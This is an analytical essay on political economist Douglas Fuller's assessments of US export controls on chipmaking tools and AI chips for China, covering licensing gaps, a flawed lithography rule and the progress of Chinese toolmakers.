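# Douglas Fuller's assessment of US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools

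## Who Douglas Fuller is and what the US controls restrict

Douglas B. Fuller is a political economist at Copenhagen Business School who studies China's chip industry. Since 2021 he has published several assessments of US export controls on that industry. Export controls require a government licence before listed goods, software or services may be supplied to particular countries or firms, or for particular uses. Fuller writes about controls on the machines that make chips and separate controls on the finished chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models.

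Fuller thinks the controls on chipmaking tools raise China's costs and could hold back its chip industry, because Chinese firms cannot replace the most important machines. But US officials granted licences so freely in the first year that the controls lost much of their effect. In *Tech War or Phony War* (2023), his most detailed account, Fuller attributes the advanced chip in a 2023 Huawei phone directly to loose licensing. He wrote in *Navigating the Chip War* (July 2023) that US policy had "not succeeded nearly as well" in keeping AI chips out of China.

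Most of these judgments date from 2023, and Fuller later became more favourable about the tool controls. In September 2024, he saw "evidence of significant success" in limiting the growth of China's advanced chipmaking for the next decade (Fuller 2024, *From broad unilateralism to narrow multilateralism in semiconductor chip controls*).

### Career and method

Fuller took his doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then held posts in the United States, Britain, mainland China and Hong Kong, according to his staff page at Copenhagen Business School. His book *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (2016), on firms and politics in China's technological development, draws on 499 interviews over fifteen years. Georgetown University's *Assessing the Effectiveness of China's Industrial Policy* describes a talk in which he argued that China's chip policy fits a familiar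 criticism, that the state spends heavily and gets more production but not much technological catch-up. His forecasts for Chinese toolmakers reflect the same doubt about what state spending can achieve.

He also has unusual access to the chip industry. Since 2023 he has sat on the IC50 Committee, which brings Chinese and foreign chip executives together for an annual dialogue, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Douglas Fuller* profile. His work on the controls draws on conversations with people in the industry, sales data from investment banks and close reading of the rules.

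Fuller's claims about the rules are easier to check than his claims about sales. The rules are public, so anyone with the formula can test his claim that the original 2022 limits on one class of lithography machine contained a wrong constant and therefore covered no existing machine. Most of his figures for who sold which tools to which Chinese factory in 2021 and 2022 come from a single bank report that, he notes, "must remain anonymous", and outsiders cannot see how the bank gathered them.

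Fuller relies most on interviews for the claims that readers are least able to check. He cites one interview, held on 5 September 2023 with a source close to American toolmakers, for his statement that US officials were approving licences widely, with little regard to their own technical standards. For his report that industry insiders wrote some of those standards to be ineffective, he cites an interview of the same date, quite possibly with the same person. Such a source is well placed to know, and the licensing claim is somewhat more credible because toolmakers had little to gain from reports of lax licensing, which could prompt a crackdown. But the interview is thin support for a claim about a whole year of government decisions, and the claim needs backing from sales records and evidence of what Chinese factories made.

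### How a chip is made and who supplies the machines

Engineers design a chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software. A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer, and another plant packages and tests the chips. Each generation of the fab's process is called a node and is named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The fab repeats the same few operations at least fifty times, and often hundreds of times for an advanced chip.

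Deposition adds a thin film to the wafer, lithography prints the circuit pattern on it with light, and etching then removes the unneeded material. Process control machines inspect the wafer for defects and measure whether each step stayed within its narrow limits. These machines matter because they help keep yield high, which is the share of chips on a wafer that work. A fab pays to process the whole wafer regardless of how many chips work, so a low yield makes each working chip more expensive.

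Firms from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan dominate the market for these machines. In an interview with Kuo (2023), in *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry*, Fuller went through them by type:

- **Lithography:** The Dutch firm ASML dominates, with some minor Japanese competitors. ASML alone makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced kind, and it also leads in deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before.
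- **Etching:** Lam Research of the United States leads, followed by Japan's Tokyo Electron and the American firm Applied Materials.
- **Deposition:** Chinese firms had reached 25 percent of purchases by Chinese contract chipmakers in the first ten months of 2022, mainly for older processes and less critical tasks. Foreign firms kept the advanced work.
- **Process control:** Almost all of this equipment is critical, and buyers are wary of unproven suppliers. The American firm KLA is far ahead in measurement.

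The United States has no lithography maker, but it has leverage over ASML because ASML's machines contain a good deal of American technology, notably the light source from its subsidiary Cymer. American firms hold near-monopolies on specific kinds of etching, deposition and process control machines.

A fab without EUV can expose the same layer several times to print finer patterns than its DUV machines can print in one pass. Every industry expert Fuller spoke to in China believed that SMIC, the country's leading maker of logic chips (the kind that do the computing), had made its first 7 nm chip this way. He reports this in *Export Controls Effectively Constrain China's Advance in Microchip Production* (2023), a brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), and adds that such a process has very low yields.

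### The controls on Huawei, 2019 to 2020

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the controls and grants or refuses licences. In May 2019 it added Huawei to its Entity List, which names organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. The aim was to stop Huawei from supplying 5G networks around the world. According to Fuller's *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021), the underlying worry was that US forces abroad might have to rely on networks open to the Chinese state.

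The officials behind the move were thinking of ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival of Huawei. In 2018 similar measures had cut ZTE off from American chips and threatened its survival within weeks. Fuller thinks the officials drew the wrong lesson from that case. ZTE depended on foreign chips, while Huawei had a strong design arm of its own, HiSilicon. The Entity List rules also had a gap that mattered far more for Huawei than for ZTE.

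The rules left a gap because they covered only American software and hardware with a certain share of content produced in the United States. They dated from before companies commonly designed products in one country and had them made in another. Qualcomm could design a chip entirely in the United States, pay the Taiwanese contract manufacturer TSMC to make it, and sell it to Huawei without a licence. TSMC could also keep making the chips that Huawei had already designed. In 2019 Huawei mostly lost software: Google's app store for its phones and, once existing licences ran out, the American EDA tools it needed for new designs. Three firms with mainly American technology held about 73 percent of the world market for those tools in 2018. Even so, Fuller estimated that the loss would not have hurt Huawei's 5G equipment for about two years.

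BIS closed the gap by restricting the chipmakers that supplied Huawei. In May 2020 it proposed a new version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. It issued the final text on 17 August. From then on, chipmakers anywhere needed a licence to use American machines to make chips for Huawei. TSMC could not run its advanced fabs without such machines, so Huawei's legal orders for advanced chips ended that September.

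Huawei had stockpiled chips before the deadline, in some cases enough for eighteen months. Fuller recounts that it still abandoned the high-end smartphone market, and that from 2021 its sales outside China fell behind those of its Swedish competitor Ericsson. American suppliers also looked for ways to avoid the controls. KLA's chief executive told investors in May 2020 that the company would consider moving more production to Southeast Asia, where the controls would not apply.

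When BIS put SMIC, Huawei's future supplier, on the Entity List in December 2020, it restricted only equipment for processes of 10 nm and below, and it did not apply the special Huawei version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule. SMIC could therefore still buy American-brand machines made in Southeast Asia, including machines capable of 10 nm and below, according to Fuller's industry sources.

### From one company to a whole industry

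On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration moved from listing firms to restricting technologies. The new controls applied to tools for any fab in China working at or beyond these levels:

| Type of chip | Threshold | Leading Chinese maker |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 16/14 nm | SMIC |
| DRAM, a computer's working memory | 18 nm half-pitch | CXMT |
| NAND flash, used for storage | 128 layers | YMTC |

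Half-pitch measures how closely the features of a memory chip are spaced. NAND makers advance by stacking more layers of memory cells, so the unit for NAND is the number of layers.

The October package also introduced the US persons rule, which bars US citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chipmaking in China without a licence. Because the rule applies wherever the machines come from, it closed the Southeast Asian route. Separate limits covered powerful chips for AI and high-end computing.

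At first the United States acted alone. The Commerce Department told critics that American firms monopolised eleven pieces of equipment that every advanced fab needed, and that talks with the other two supplier countries, Japan and the Netherlands, were under way. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023. On 17 October 2023, BIS revised the US rules, tightening the limits on lithography and narrowing the technical definitions for other tools. The Dutch controls took effect at the start of 2024.

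The controls have changed since Fuller wrote his 2023 assessments. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is critical for AI, and updated the list of controlled tools, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. The same package extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to advanced chipmaking tools, and Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* describes a second, broader version for sixteen Chinese entities, including SMIC subsidiaries and Huawei-linked fabs. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked exports of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed for China, and in July it reversed that decision. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for certain more advanced AI chips case by case. It then put a 25 percent tariff on some advanced computing chips and, around the same time, gave TSMC a licence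 to ship American tools to its fabs in China, according to CEPA's *US Chips and China*.

### What would count as success

Whether controls like these work depends on their goal. In the DIIS brief, Fuller says the American goal is to "increase the cost of China's advanced chipmaking, not prevent it entirely". He grants that China could make chips with only its own machines, though very inefficiently. The controls should stop China from being a "fast follower", a country that keeps close behind the leaders.

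Fuller gives two accounts of how far a fast follower trails the frontier and does not reconcile them. Two of his 2023 articles put the gap at one to two generations, while the DIIS brief describes a fast follower as a country that makes chips "efficiently at scale several generations behind the tech frontier". The criterion of efficiency and scale is probably more useful than the distance, because outsiders can look at yields, costs and volumes rather than just checking whether a chip exists.

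In February 2024, Fuller told a seminar in Cambridge that China's chip policy had been quite successful and that the country could now produce 5 nm chips despite the controls, according to the organisers' summary in Jesus College, Cambridge's *China and the global semiconductor industry*. Seven months later, he found that the controls had achieved significant success. Both can be true if SMIC can make 5 nm chips but only in small numbers and at high cost.

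The risk of such a loose standard is that almost any Chinese advance can be called costly, and chipmakers do not usually publish the yields that would show whether it was. The test is meaningful only if someone says in advance what volume, at what cost, would count as failure, and Fuller gives no such figure.

Officials in Washington have also set a more ambitious goal than Fuller's. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. With that goal, there is always a case for another restriction. Because Fuller's aim was more limited, in September 2023 he wanted the United States and its allies to keep the controls they had and opposed extending them to mature nodes (28 nm and above), which he called "excessively punitive mission creep".

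## Why Fuller expected Chinese toolmakers to stay behind

Fuller could recommend limited controls because he did not expect Chinese firms to replace the machines that the controls covered. In the September 2023 DIIS brief, he predicted that China "still won't catch up" in critical tools, even if Washington and its allies added no restrictions. These are the machines on which the precision and yield of an advanced process depend. He expected Chinese firms to do well in simpler equipment, where they were already gaining ground.

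### Suppliers, customers and data

Critical chipmaking tools come only from the three supplier countries, all of which had agreed to controls by the spring of 2023. The firms there built up their skills over decades, and when one loses its lead in a type of machine, it usually loses it to another established firm. A newcomer therefore has few places to learn how to make these tools and little precedent for entering the market.

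A Chinese toolmaker also has to persuade a chipmaker to try its machine. In 2021 Fuller cited an estimate that a Chinese tool would need to promise a yield at least 10 percent better before customers would switch. A lower price does not help much, because chipmakers also rely on their suppliers' long experience to improve production.

Fuller argues that toolmakers improve by working closely with leading chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and by seeing how their own machines run in the most advanced fabs. His example in *Tech War or Phony War* is KLA's lead in process control. KLA collects data from its machines in advanced fabs and uses it to make its measuring equipment more precise. A rival with no machines in those fabs lacks this data, however much money it has.

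Chinese toolmakers are small and technically behind, and Fuller thought foreign chipmakers would not buy from them while political tensions lasted. He told Kuo in October 2023 that demand was also shifting in favour of the established toolmakers. Advanced chips need more etching and deposition steps than older ones. The market for etching tools had doubled as logic chips went from 16/14 nm to 5 nm and NAND from 64 layers to 192, and most of the factories making chips this advanced are outside China.

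Fuller called the likely result a "Galapagos effect", after the islands where species evolved in isolation. Chinese toolmakers would go on supplying China's older fabs while the rest of the industry moved ahead, so they could sell more machines every year and still fall further behind. He did not think smuggling would solve the chipmakers' problem either, because toolmakers ship advanced machines in small numbers and the machines typically need servicing at least every six months.

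The weakest step in Fuller's argument is the one about the three countries. In July 2023, two months before the DIIS brief, he wrote that export licences were "easily obtained from Japan". Easy licensing weakens the controls, but it doesn't help Chinese toolmakers much, because SMIC has less reason to take a chance on a local machine if it can still buy Japanese ones.

### Why satellites turned out differently

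Export controls have sometimes created the competitor they were meant to hold back. Fuller's example in the DIIS brief is the Chinese satellite industry, which arose after the United States restricted sales of its satellite technology to China. He gives two reasons. Other countries had satellite technology and were willing to work with China. Satellite making is also vertically integrated, meaning one organisation can carry out most of the stages itself, which suited state-owned enterprises working towards a goal set from above.

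Fuller expected Chinese toolmakers to stay behind for two reasons. The foreign suppliers of chipmaking tools are all in countries that signed up to the controls. Toolmakers also need constant exchange with their customers, which a ministry cannot create by order.

Since then, Huawei has tried to build such exchanges inside China, as Fuller describes in his chapter of a report on Chinese export controls by Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues (2026). Huawei has connections to four new chipmaking companies, perhaps with equity stakes in three of them, and has worked with all the major Chinese toolmakers that supply them. This gives the toolmakers a demanding customer that wants them to succeed. That customer is a weaker substitute for TSMC, because a toolmaker can only learn from the processes its customer runs, but Chinese toolmakers are less isolated than the 2023 argument assumed.

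### What Chinese fabs were buying

Chinese companies had less than 3 percent of the world market for fab equipment in 2021. Market share is a weak measure of quality, so Fuller also used a survey by the bank UBS. Seventy percent of respondents rated local equipment slightly or much worse than foreign equipment in stability, precision and reliability. Ninety-seven percent expected Chinese firms to break through in non-critical equipment within three years, but only 3 percent expected it in critical equipment. Fuller does not give the number of respondents or say how UBS chose them. The second result is also a forecast by customers, who may have been expressing the industry's usual caution about new suppliers.

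The purchase figures in Fuller's *Tech War or Phony War* are more useful. They come from the anonymous bank report and cover three buyers: the NAND maker YMTC; Hua Hong, a contract chipmaker that works mostly at older nodes; and GTA, a state-controlled firm that mainly makes power and analogue chips. Each etching share below is the combined share of the Chinese suppliers he names.

| Buyer | Period | Chinese share of etching purchases | Chinese share of deposition purchases |
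|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | 2021 | 20.7% | 10.1% |
| Hua Hong | January to October 2022 | 37.8% | 14.3% |
| GTA | January to October 2022 | about 87% | 53% |

Less advanced factories bought more from Chinese firms. The least advanced switched quickly, and foreign suppliers' share of GTA's etching tool purchases fell by 45 percentage points in a single year. At Hua Hong, the American firm Lam Research still had almost half of etching tool sales and the Chinese firm AMEC had 28.9 percent, while most other foreign sellers had nearly disappeared.

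These figures fit Fuller's argument, with some reservations. The YMTC figures are a year older than the others, which may explain part of the difference. GTA's purchases may reflect its owner's wishes as much as the quality of the tools, and Fuller takes them as a sign of government support for local suppliers. The shares also don't show which steps the machines performed. A fifth of YMTC's etching purchases is a fair amount for an advanced factory, and it would count against Fuller's argument if those machines were doing critical work. Fuller says AMEC was selling tools for non-critical and semi-critical etching at 28 nm, but only for non-critical etching at 5 nm.

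AMEC was claiming much more by September 2023. It said in a marketing presentation that it could supply 90 percent of the etching tools needed by a NAND maker, which Fuller identifies as YMTC, once customers had verified its machines. Fuller reports the claim without accepting it, and in 2026 he suggested that such presentations may be meant to attract state support.

He was firmer about a figure that Reuters reported in October 2023. Citing data from Huatai, a Chinese investment bank, it said local toolmakers had won almost half of all orders in the first eight months of the year. Fuller checked the Huatai report and found that it counted machines, so a cheap machine counted as much as an expensive one. It also covered few buyers. SMIC appeared only through a fab in Shaoxing with very mature technology, and CXMT did not appear at all. The only local sales to an advanced fab were two machines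 for Hua Hong's most advanced plant. Meanwhile, Chinese chipmakers were importing large numbers of costly foreign tools, which would push the local share of spending well below half. Fuller's objection convincingly rules out the Huatai figure as a measure of the whole market, but he had no better figure for 2023.

### How far the controls should reach

Fuller was already worried in 2021 about the controls spreading. He argued in *China's Counter-Strategy* that the more firms they affected, the more would have a reason to help build substitutes. He had found American companies making such plans in 2020. In one exercise, toolmakers had estimated that the industry could equip a leading-edge fab without falling under US rules in four to six years, using ASML's lithography and American-brand machines made entirely abroad.

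Fuller thought plans for a second supply chain would lapse, because the controls mainly hurt Huawei. For TSMC or an American toolmaker, building one to serve "one declining customer fails any cost-benefit test". But if Washington restricted a large part of Chinese industry, he thought foreign firms as well as Chinese ones would start looking for replacements for American technology.

In March 2021, Fuller wrote that the Biden administration would at most keep the controls as they were and would more likely loosen them. He based this on thin evidence. Gina Raimondo, the nominee for commerce secretary, had criticised the listing of Huawei before backing down under pressure from Republican senators, and the names reported for lower posts also suggested looser controls. The administration instead tightened the controls in October 2022.

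By Fuller's own reasoning, the wider controls should have won Chinese substitution many more supporters. He does not address this in his 2023 articles, but his account of the later rules suggests an answer. The US persons rule blocked the toolmakers' offshore plan, and the Dutch and Japanese controls restricted the firms best placed to fill the gap. Chinese chipmakers now had a strong reason to find substitutes but fewer partners who could provide them. This depends on the allies maintaining their controls. In *U.S. Controls on China Chip Tech will Crack if Tightened too Far* (2022), in Nikkei Asia, Fuller had warned that restricting older equipment could fracture a fragile alliance.

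His advice in 2023 against controls on mature nodes follows from the same concern. The purchase figures suggest another reason to avoid such controls, since Chinese toolmakers are strongest at older nodes and a ban there would remove their foreign competitors from the factories where they are readiest to take over. Fuller's page at Copenhagen Business School lists an article called *China 'legacy' chip fears best addressed with targeted measures*, where "legacy" means mature.

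US policy has since moved closer to the limit Fuller set. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted some shipments of American tools to Hua Hong, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, which could not establish how many suppliers or factories the order covered. This may be the mission creep Fuller opposed, depending on which factories are affected. Hua Hong mostly makes basic chips, but according to Fuller's notes, its most advanced plant uses a 28 to 14 nm process, which reaches the 2022 threshold.

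### The market that was supposed to shrink

Fuller also doubted Chinese toolmakers because he thought their home market was losing importance, an argument that has not held up well. China had built its electric car industry partly by creating huge demand at home, but he argued that subsidies in the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan were moving demand for chipmaking tools elsewhere. He expected this to leave Chinese toolmakers with a smaller base from which to challenge the incumbents, and Beijing with less leverage over foreign suppliers.

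In July 2023 Fuller wrote, based on data he had obtained privately, that China might spend only $13 billion on chipmaking equipment that year. In September he expected Chinese capital spending to fall by about a third, compared with a 22.5 percent fall worldwide. By November he described China's equipment sales for 2023 as very strong, after chipmakers rushed to buy foreign machines in the third quarter.

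The sales continued after the rush. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together earned nearly $19 billion in China in their 2025 financial years, according to Index.vn's *China's imports of semiconductor manufacturing equipment rise from Southeast Asia*, which summarises an analysis by Nikkei Asia. These three American firms alone took in much more than Fuller had expected China to spend on all suppliers in 2023. China supplied over 30 percent of each firm's revenue. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* reports that, at each toolmaker it examined, the share of worldwide revenue from Chinese state-owned enterprises more than doubled between 2022 and 2024.

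So China kept its leverage as a customer, and its toolmakers had a large and growing home market. But the sales figures also support the rest of Fuller's case, because Chinese fabs would probably not have spent so much on American machines if local ones could do the same work. Some of the buying was probably stockpiling against future controls, but that also suggests the fabs could not easily replace the machines.

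### Do the controls speed up substitution?

Many critics of the controls think they have backfired. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that US and allied controls accelerated China's push to make its own tools. When advanced foreign machines became unavailable, Chinese fabs had more reason to buy local ones and to work with local toolmakers to develop them. The extra demand almost certainly helped Chinese suppliers grow. A report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2024) emphasises that American toolmakers lose revenue that would have paid for research as Chinese factories redesign their production lines to avoid American tools.

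The usual reply is that China would have tried to reduce its dependence on foreign chips and tools anyway. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that this was official Chinese policy before the United States cut off ZTE in April 2018. It cites a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, the government's plan for upgrading industry. The Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* calls the critics' diagnosis "exactly backward".

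Fuller's own history of the period makes it hard to argue that the controls had no effect on China's push for self-reliance in chips. China had the ambition earlier but spent little on it. Only 4.2 percent of the first round of the Big Fund, the state's investment fund for chips, went to equipment and materials. In 2018 the United States put a 25 percent tariff on Chinese chips and nearly destroyed ZTE, but Fuller found no renewed push even then. The push came after the Huawei listing in May 2019. A second round of the fund, with much more for tools, followed in July, and new tax breaks for toolmakers came in August 2020. A third round worth 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, started in 2024.

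The controls' effect on results is harder to establish. The gains at Hua Hong and GTA came almost entirely before 7 October 2022, so they are not evidence of what the broader controls did. They may have resulted from the earlier listings of Huawei and SMIC or from state funding, which was partly a response to those listings.

Looser controls might not have held Chinese toolmakers back either. Fuller noted in November 2023 that generous licensing could give them time to catch up, but that Chinese chipmakers might also lose interest in local tools if they could count on getting foreign ones. Controls can speed up Chinese toolmaking and still slow down Chinese chipmaking if local tools improve too slowly to make up for the foreign ones that fabs can't get. Fuller argues that this would happen with critical tools.

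### Chinese toolmakers in 2025 and 2026

Fuller returned to the subject in 2026, when the three years covered by the UBS survey ended. In his chapter of the report by Qiao-Franco and colleagues, he again calls the drive for local equipment "partially successful", with gains in non-critical and semi-critical tools for mature fabs. He names NAURA, AMEC and ACM Research as significant suppliers in etching and deposition. Much of the chapter's detail, including what AMEC and NAURA can make at each node, repeats his 2023 article, so it is better evidence of his opinion than of the state of the market.

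Fuller has become less certain. In 2023 he wrote that China would not catch up. In 2026 he finds it "still unclear" how effective the Chinese response will be in building an independent supply chain, and he does not repeat the Galapagos forecast. He also mentions new advantages for Chinese toolmakers. A Taiwanese official told him in October 2024 that they were trying to recruit staff in Taiwan, which would give them experience from an industry that will not buy their machines. China's restrictions on rare earth exports could also give NAURA cheaper materials than its foreign rivals. The report's opening summary goes further than Fuller's chapter, suggesting that the Chinese efforts "may well defeat the original intent" of the US controls.

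The range of Chinese tools has grown. TechNode's *Semicon China 2025* (2025) reported from a Shanghai trade fair that year that SiCarrier, a Huawei-linked company founded in 2021, showed almost every type of chipmaking machine except lithography machines. But Fuller's doubts were always about whether Chinese tools would run reliably in a fab, which may be years away for a machine shown at a trade fair.

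Fuller's forecast has held up best in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's main hope in this field, was supposed to launch a machine for 28 nm chips by the end of 2023. Fuller wrote in 2026 that none of SMEE's announced breakthroughs had led to a machine in a mass-production fab, and that he knew of no evidence that the company could supply such a machine even for 90 nm chips.

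A more serious challenge came in December 2025, when Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. ASML, which has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, replied that copying its technology was "no small feat", according to a copy of the report on SemiWiki. Few readers of Fuller's 2023 articles would have expected a prototype so soon. But it is still a laboratory machine, and CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) says it will not be commercially viable before 2030.

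China has made its recent progress in advanced chips mostly with old foreign machines. CNAS's *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026) reports that Chinese manufacturers have upgraded older ASML equipment to make 7 nm chips, and that ASML still sells and services machines in China. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) counts several hundred DUV machines in the country and forecasts that they will print millions of high-end logic chips in 2026. Fuller was right that Chinese toolmakers would not have replaced ASML by now, but Chinese chipmakers did not need them to because they already had so many ASML machines.

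## How controlled tools still reached Chinese chip factories

Fuller's view of the tool controls changed in autumn 2023, after a new Huawei phone drew attention to SMIC's foreign machines. In his DIIS brief, published on 30 August, he had called the controls "especially effective as loopholes have been closed". Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro at almost the same time. According to CSIS, the phone's main chip, designed by HiSilicon and made by SMIC on a 7 nm process, put Huawei back in the 5G phone business after years of US controls. On 30 November, in *Tech War or Phony War*, Fuller called US licensing "surprisingly loose" and blamed it directly for the chip.

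Fuller still held that China lacked substitutes for the critical tools. If anything, the phone supported that view, because he told Kuo in October that SMIC's advanced fab was "chockablock full of American equipment". But he qualified his account of SMIC's access to those tools. In the DIIS brief, he had written that SMIC could no longer get eleven types of American equipment, or have its tools for 16/14 nm and below serviced. He also noted that SMIC had removed 14 nm from the processes listed on its website. By November he was saying that licences for American tools were widespread and that intermediaries were supplying spare parts. In hindsight, SMIC probably removed the listing to avoid attention rather than because it had lost the capability.

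### Licences, older fabs and spare parts

The October 2022 rules included technical standards to guide BIS in licensing each type of tool. Fuller bases his claim that BIS largely ignored them on a single anonymous interview, but other sources give it some support. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls* complained that licences were "handed out like candy" and that a shell company in China could get any tool. That discussion featured the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose sales data Fuller also uses, so it is not fully independent of his account. Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Commerce Department had continued to license SMIC's suppliers in at least some cases.

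SMIC also disguised where its tools were going, according to Fuller. Its place on the Entity List should have kept tools for 10 nm and below out of its advanced fab in Shanghai. But SMIC ordered tools in the names of its many older fabs, even when only the Shanghai fab could plausibly use them. Outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, bought the spare parts that kept the Shanghai machines running. One vendor was next to SMIC's Beijing fab. Fuller names no source for the orders or the vendors.

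The US government knew that tools might be moved around inside China. When a member of the public raised the risk, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its revised tool rule of October 2023, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, that such transfers already needed authorisation and that toolmakers usually had staff on site. Having staff on site is a weak safeguard because it relies on toolmakers to report their own customers.

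Fuller's last piece of evidence is the jump in imports in the third quarter of 2023. Chinese purchases from Applied Materials and Lam Research had dropped for nearly three quarters after the October 2022 controls, then rose sharply. Some of the wider surge was a rush to buy Dutch and Japanese machines before those countries' controls took full effect, but that does not explain the American sales. Fuller thinks those sales rose as companies learned what BIS would approve. But the figures do not separate advanced fabs from mature ones, and many tools for mature fabs needed no licence.

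The surge also came too late to explain the Mate 60 Pro. A fab has to install and test a new machine before using it, and an advanced chip takes months to make, so machines that arrived in the summer of 2023 could hardly have produced chips for a phone launched that August. SMIC probably already had most of what it needed, including American-brand tools made in Southeast Asia, which it could buy until October 2022. Loose licensing better explains how SMIC could increase production afterwards than how it made the first chips.

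In one well-documented case from before October 2022, Applied Materials supplied SMIC without a licence with ion implanters, machines that change the electrical properties of silicon. Kharon recounts that the company feared licensing delays could put $1 billion a year in business at risk. It partly assembled the machines in the United States and sent them to its South Korean subsidiary for completion before they went to SMIC. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million settlement over exports through the subsidiary, the agency's second-largest standalone penalty, according to Alvarez & Marsal (2026).

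A chipmaker could also buy a tool legally and then use it illegally. Since 2020, chipmakers had needed a licence to make Huawei's chips on American machines, even if the machines themselves had been imported under licence. Fuller told Kuo that SMIC was probably breaking this rule.

### Why YMTC found it harder

Fuller compares SMIC with the NAND maker YMTC, which had much more trouble getting licences. He thinks the most likely reason is that YMTC went on the Entity List in December 2022. That cannot be the whole explanation, because SMIC had already been on the list for two years.

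The terms of the two listings probably mattered more. SMIC's listing was strict only for the most advanced processes, while YMTC needed a licence even for older lithography machines. YMTC therefore faced the same licence requirement whichever factory it named in an order. This suggests that BIS could restrict a large Chinese chipmaker when it chose to, although Fuller gives no approval or refusal figures for either company. In November 2023 he told reporters that "this policy doesn't make any sense" unless Washington got tougher on SMIC, according to the Taipei Times.

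### The mistake in the lithography rule

The allegation that industry insiders had written some technical standards to be ineffective was about etching tools. Fuller added an example of his own, the rule on immersion lithography. Immersion machines are the most capable DUV machines, and they print finer patterns by putting water between the lens and the wafer. A formula from optics gives the smallest feature a machine can print:

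resolution = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

These machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. Numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which the lens can gather light, and reaches 1.35 in the best machines. The factor k1 depends on the chipmaker's process, and a lower k1 means finer patterns. Engineers normally start with the pattern they want and work out k1 from it. The rule instead fixed k1 in advance, as Lithos Graphien (2023) explains in *Litho World & Commerce*. Graphien is the pseudonym of a chip industry veteran, and Fuller takes the calculation from this article.

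The rule covered machines with a resolution of 45 nm or less. For an aperture of 1.35, the results are:

| k1 | Where the value comes from | Resolution | Within the 45 nm limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | Original US rule | 50 nm | No |
| 0.27 | Lowest usable value in practice | about 38 nm | Yes |
| 0.25 | Dutch rule of June 2023 and US rule of October 2023 | 36 nm | Yes |

At a k1 of 0.35, a machine would have needed an aperture of 1.5 to fall under the rule, and no immersion machine had one. Fuller is right about the error, but it is poor evidence that anyone inserted it deliberately in 2022. Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories*, a technology distributor's copy of the US control list, lists the 0.35 under entry 3B001. That entry already existed in October 2022, when BIS put its new tool controls in a separate entry. The constant may have been left over from an older rule.

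SMIC's hardest problem was aligning repeated exposures, which even a correct resolution limit would not have measured. To make 7 nm chips without EUV, a fab has to expose some layers three or four times, and each exposure must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. The alignment error is called overlay.

Fabs normally send a wafer through whichever of several matched machines is free, which almost doubles the overlay error. Lithos Graphien says a fab can reduce this error by keeping the wafer on one machine, taking more measurements, or stripping off a bad exposure and printing it again. All of this costs money; if 30 percent of exposures have to be redone, for example, the fab needs 30 percent more machines. The controls could therefore make 7 nm production expensive without preventing it, which was the goal Fuller had described in his brief.

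### What changed in October 2023

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had told Congress in September that the coming revisions would close the loopholes. Fuller thought they improved the lithography rules but created many possible new gaps. An industry contact called the revisions a "hot mess" in a private message to him. The rule's text supports some of his criticisms better than others.

Fuller is right that BIS changed the wording for many tools from "capable of" an advanced process to "designed for" one. The new wording could let through a machine built for older chips that a fab can adapt to make newer ones. One company told BIS that multiple exposures can make equipment intended for larger features print smaller ones. But the old wording had its own problem, as another company pointed out, because it covered tungsten deposition tools that fabs had used for more than two decades to make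 90 nm and older chips.

The new wording did not remove the separate control on how a tool is used. An exporter still needed a licence if it knew the equipment was going to a fab that makes advanced chips, or if it knew the equipment would make chips in China but not how advanced they would be. A certificate from the buyer was not enough on its own. These rules narrow the gap on paper, but a buyer who falsely claimed an order was for an older fab would get around them unless the exporter had reason to doubt the claim.

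Fuller also wrote that the rules did not cover spare parts unless they were for specifically listed equipment. BIS did exclude replacement parts for finished machines from its controls on toolmaking in China, but it still controlled parts for use in fabs making advanced chips. SMIC's vendors were useful to it because they hid where the parts were going.

Fuller also wrote that research fabs could buy equipment. The text of the rules partly supports this, because the control on use applied to facilities where advanced chips are produced, and a fab that only does research might fall outside it. But listed tools still needed a licence to go to China, and the toolmaking control could apply to a research centre testing unfinished machines.

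His point about third-country firms needs a similar qualification. The new exemption from the US persons rule covered only companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied and partner countries, provided that no company from China or another arms-embargoed country held a majority stake. It still allowed Americans working for toolmakers from allied countries to do work that the 2022 rule had forbidden.

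Fuller had expected the narrower standards to lead to fewer refusals. BIS made that more likely with a change he does not mention, a presumption of approval when a foreign product outside US control could do the same job. BIS also noted that licences generally last four years, so some granted during the loose period could remain usable until 2027 unless it withdrew them.

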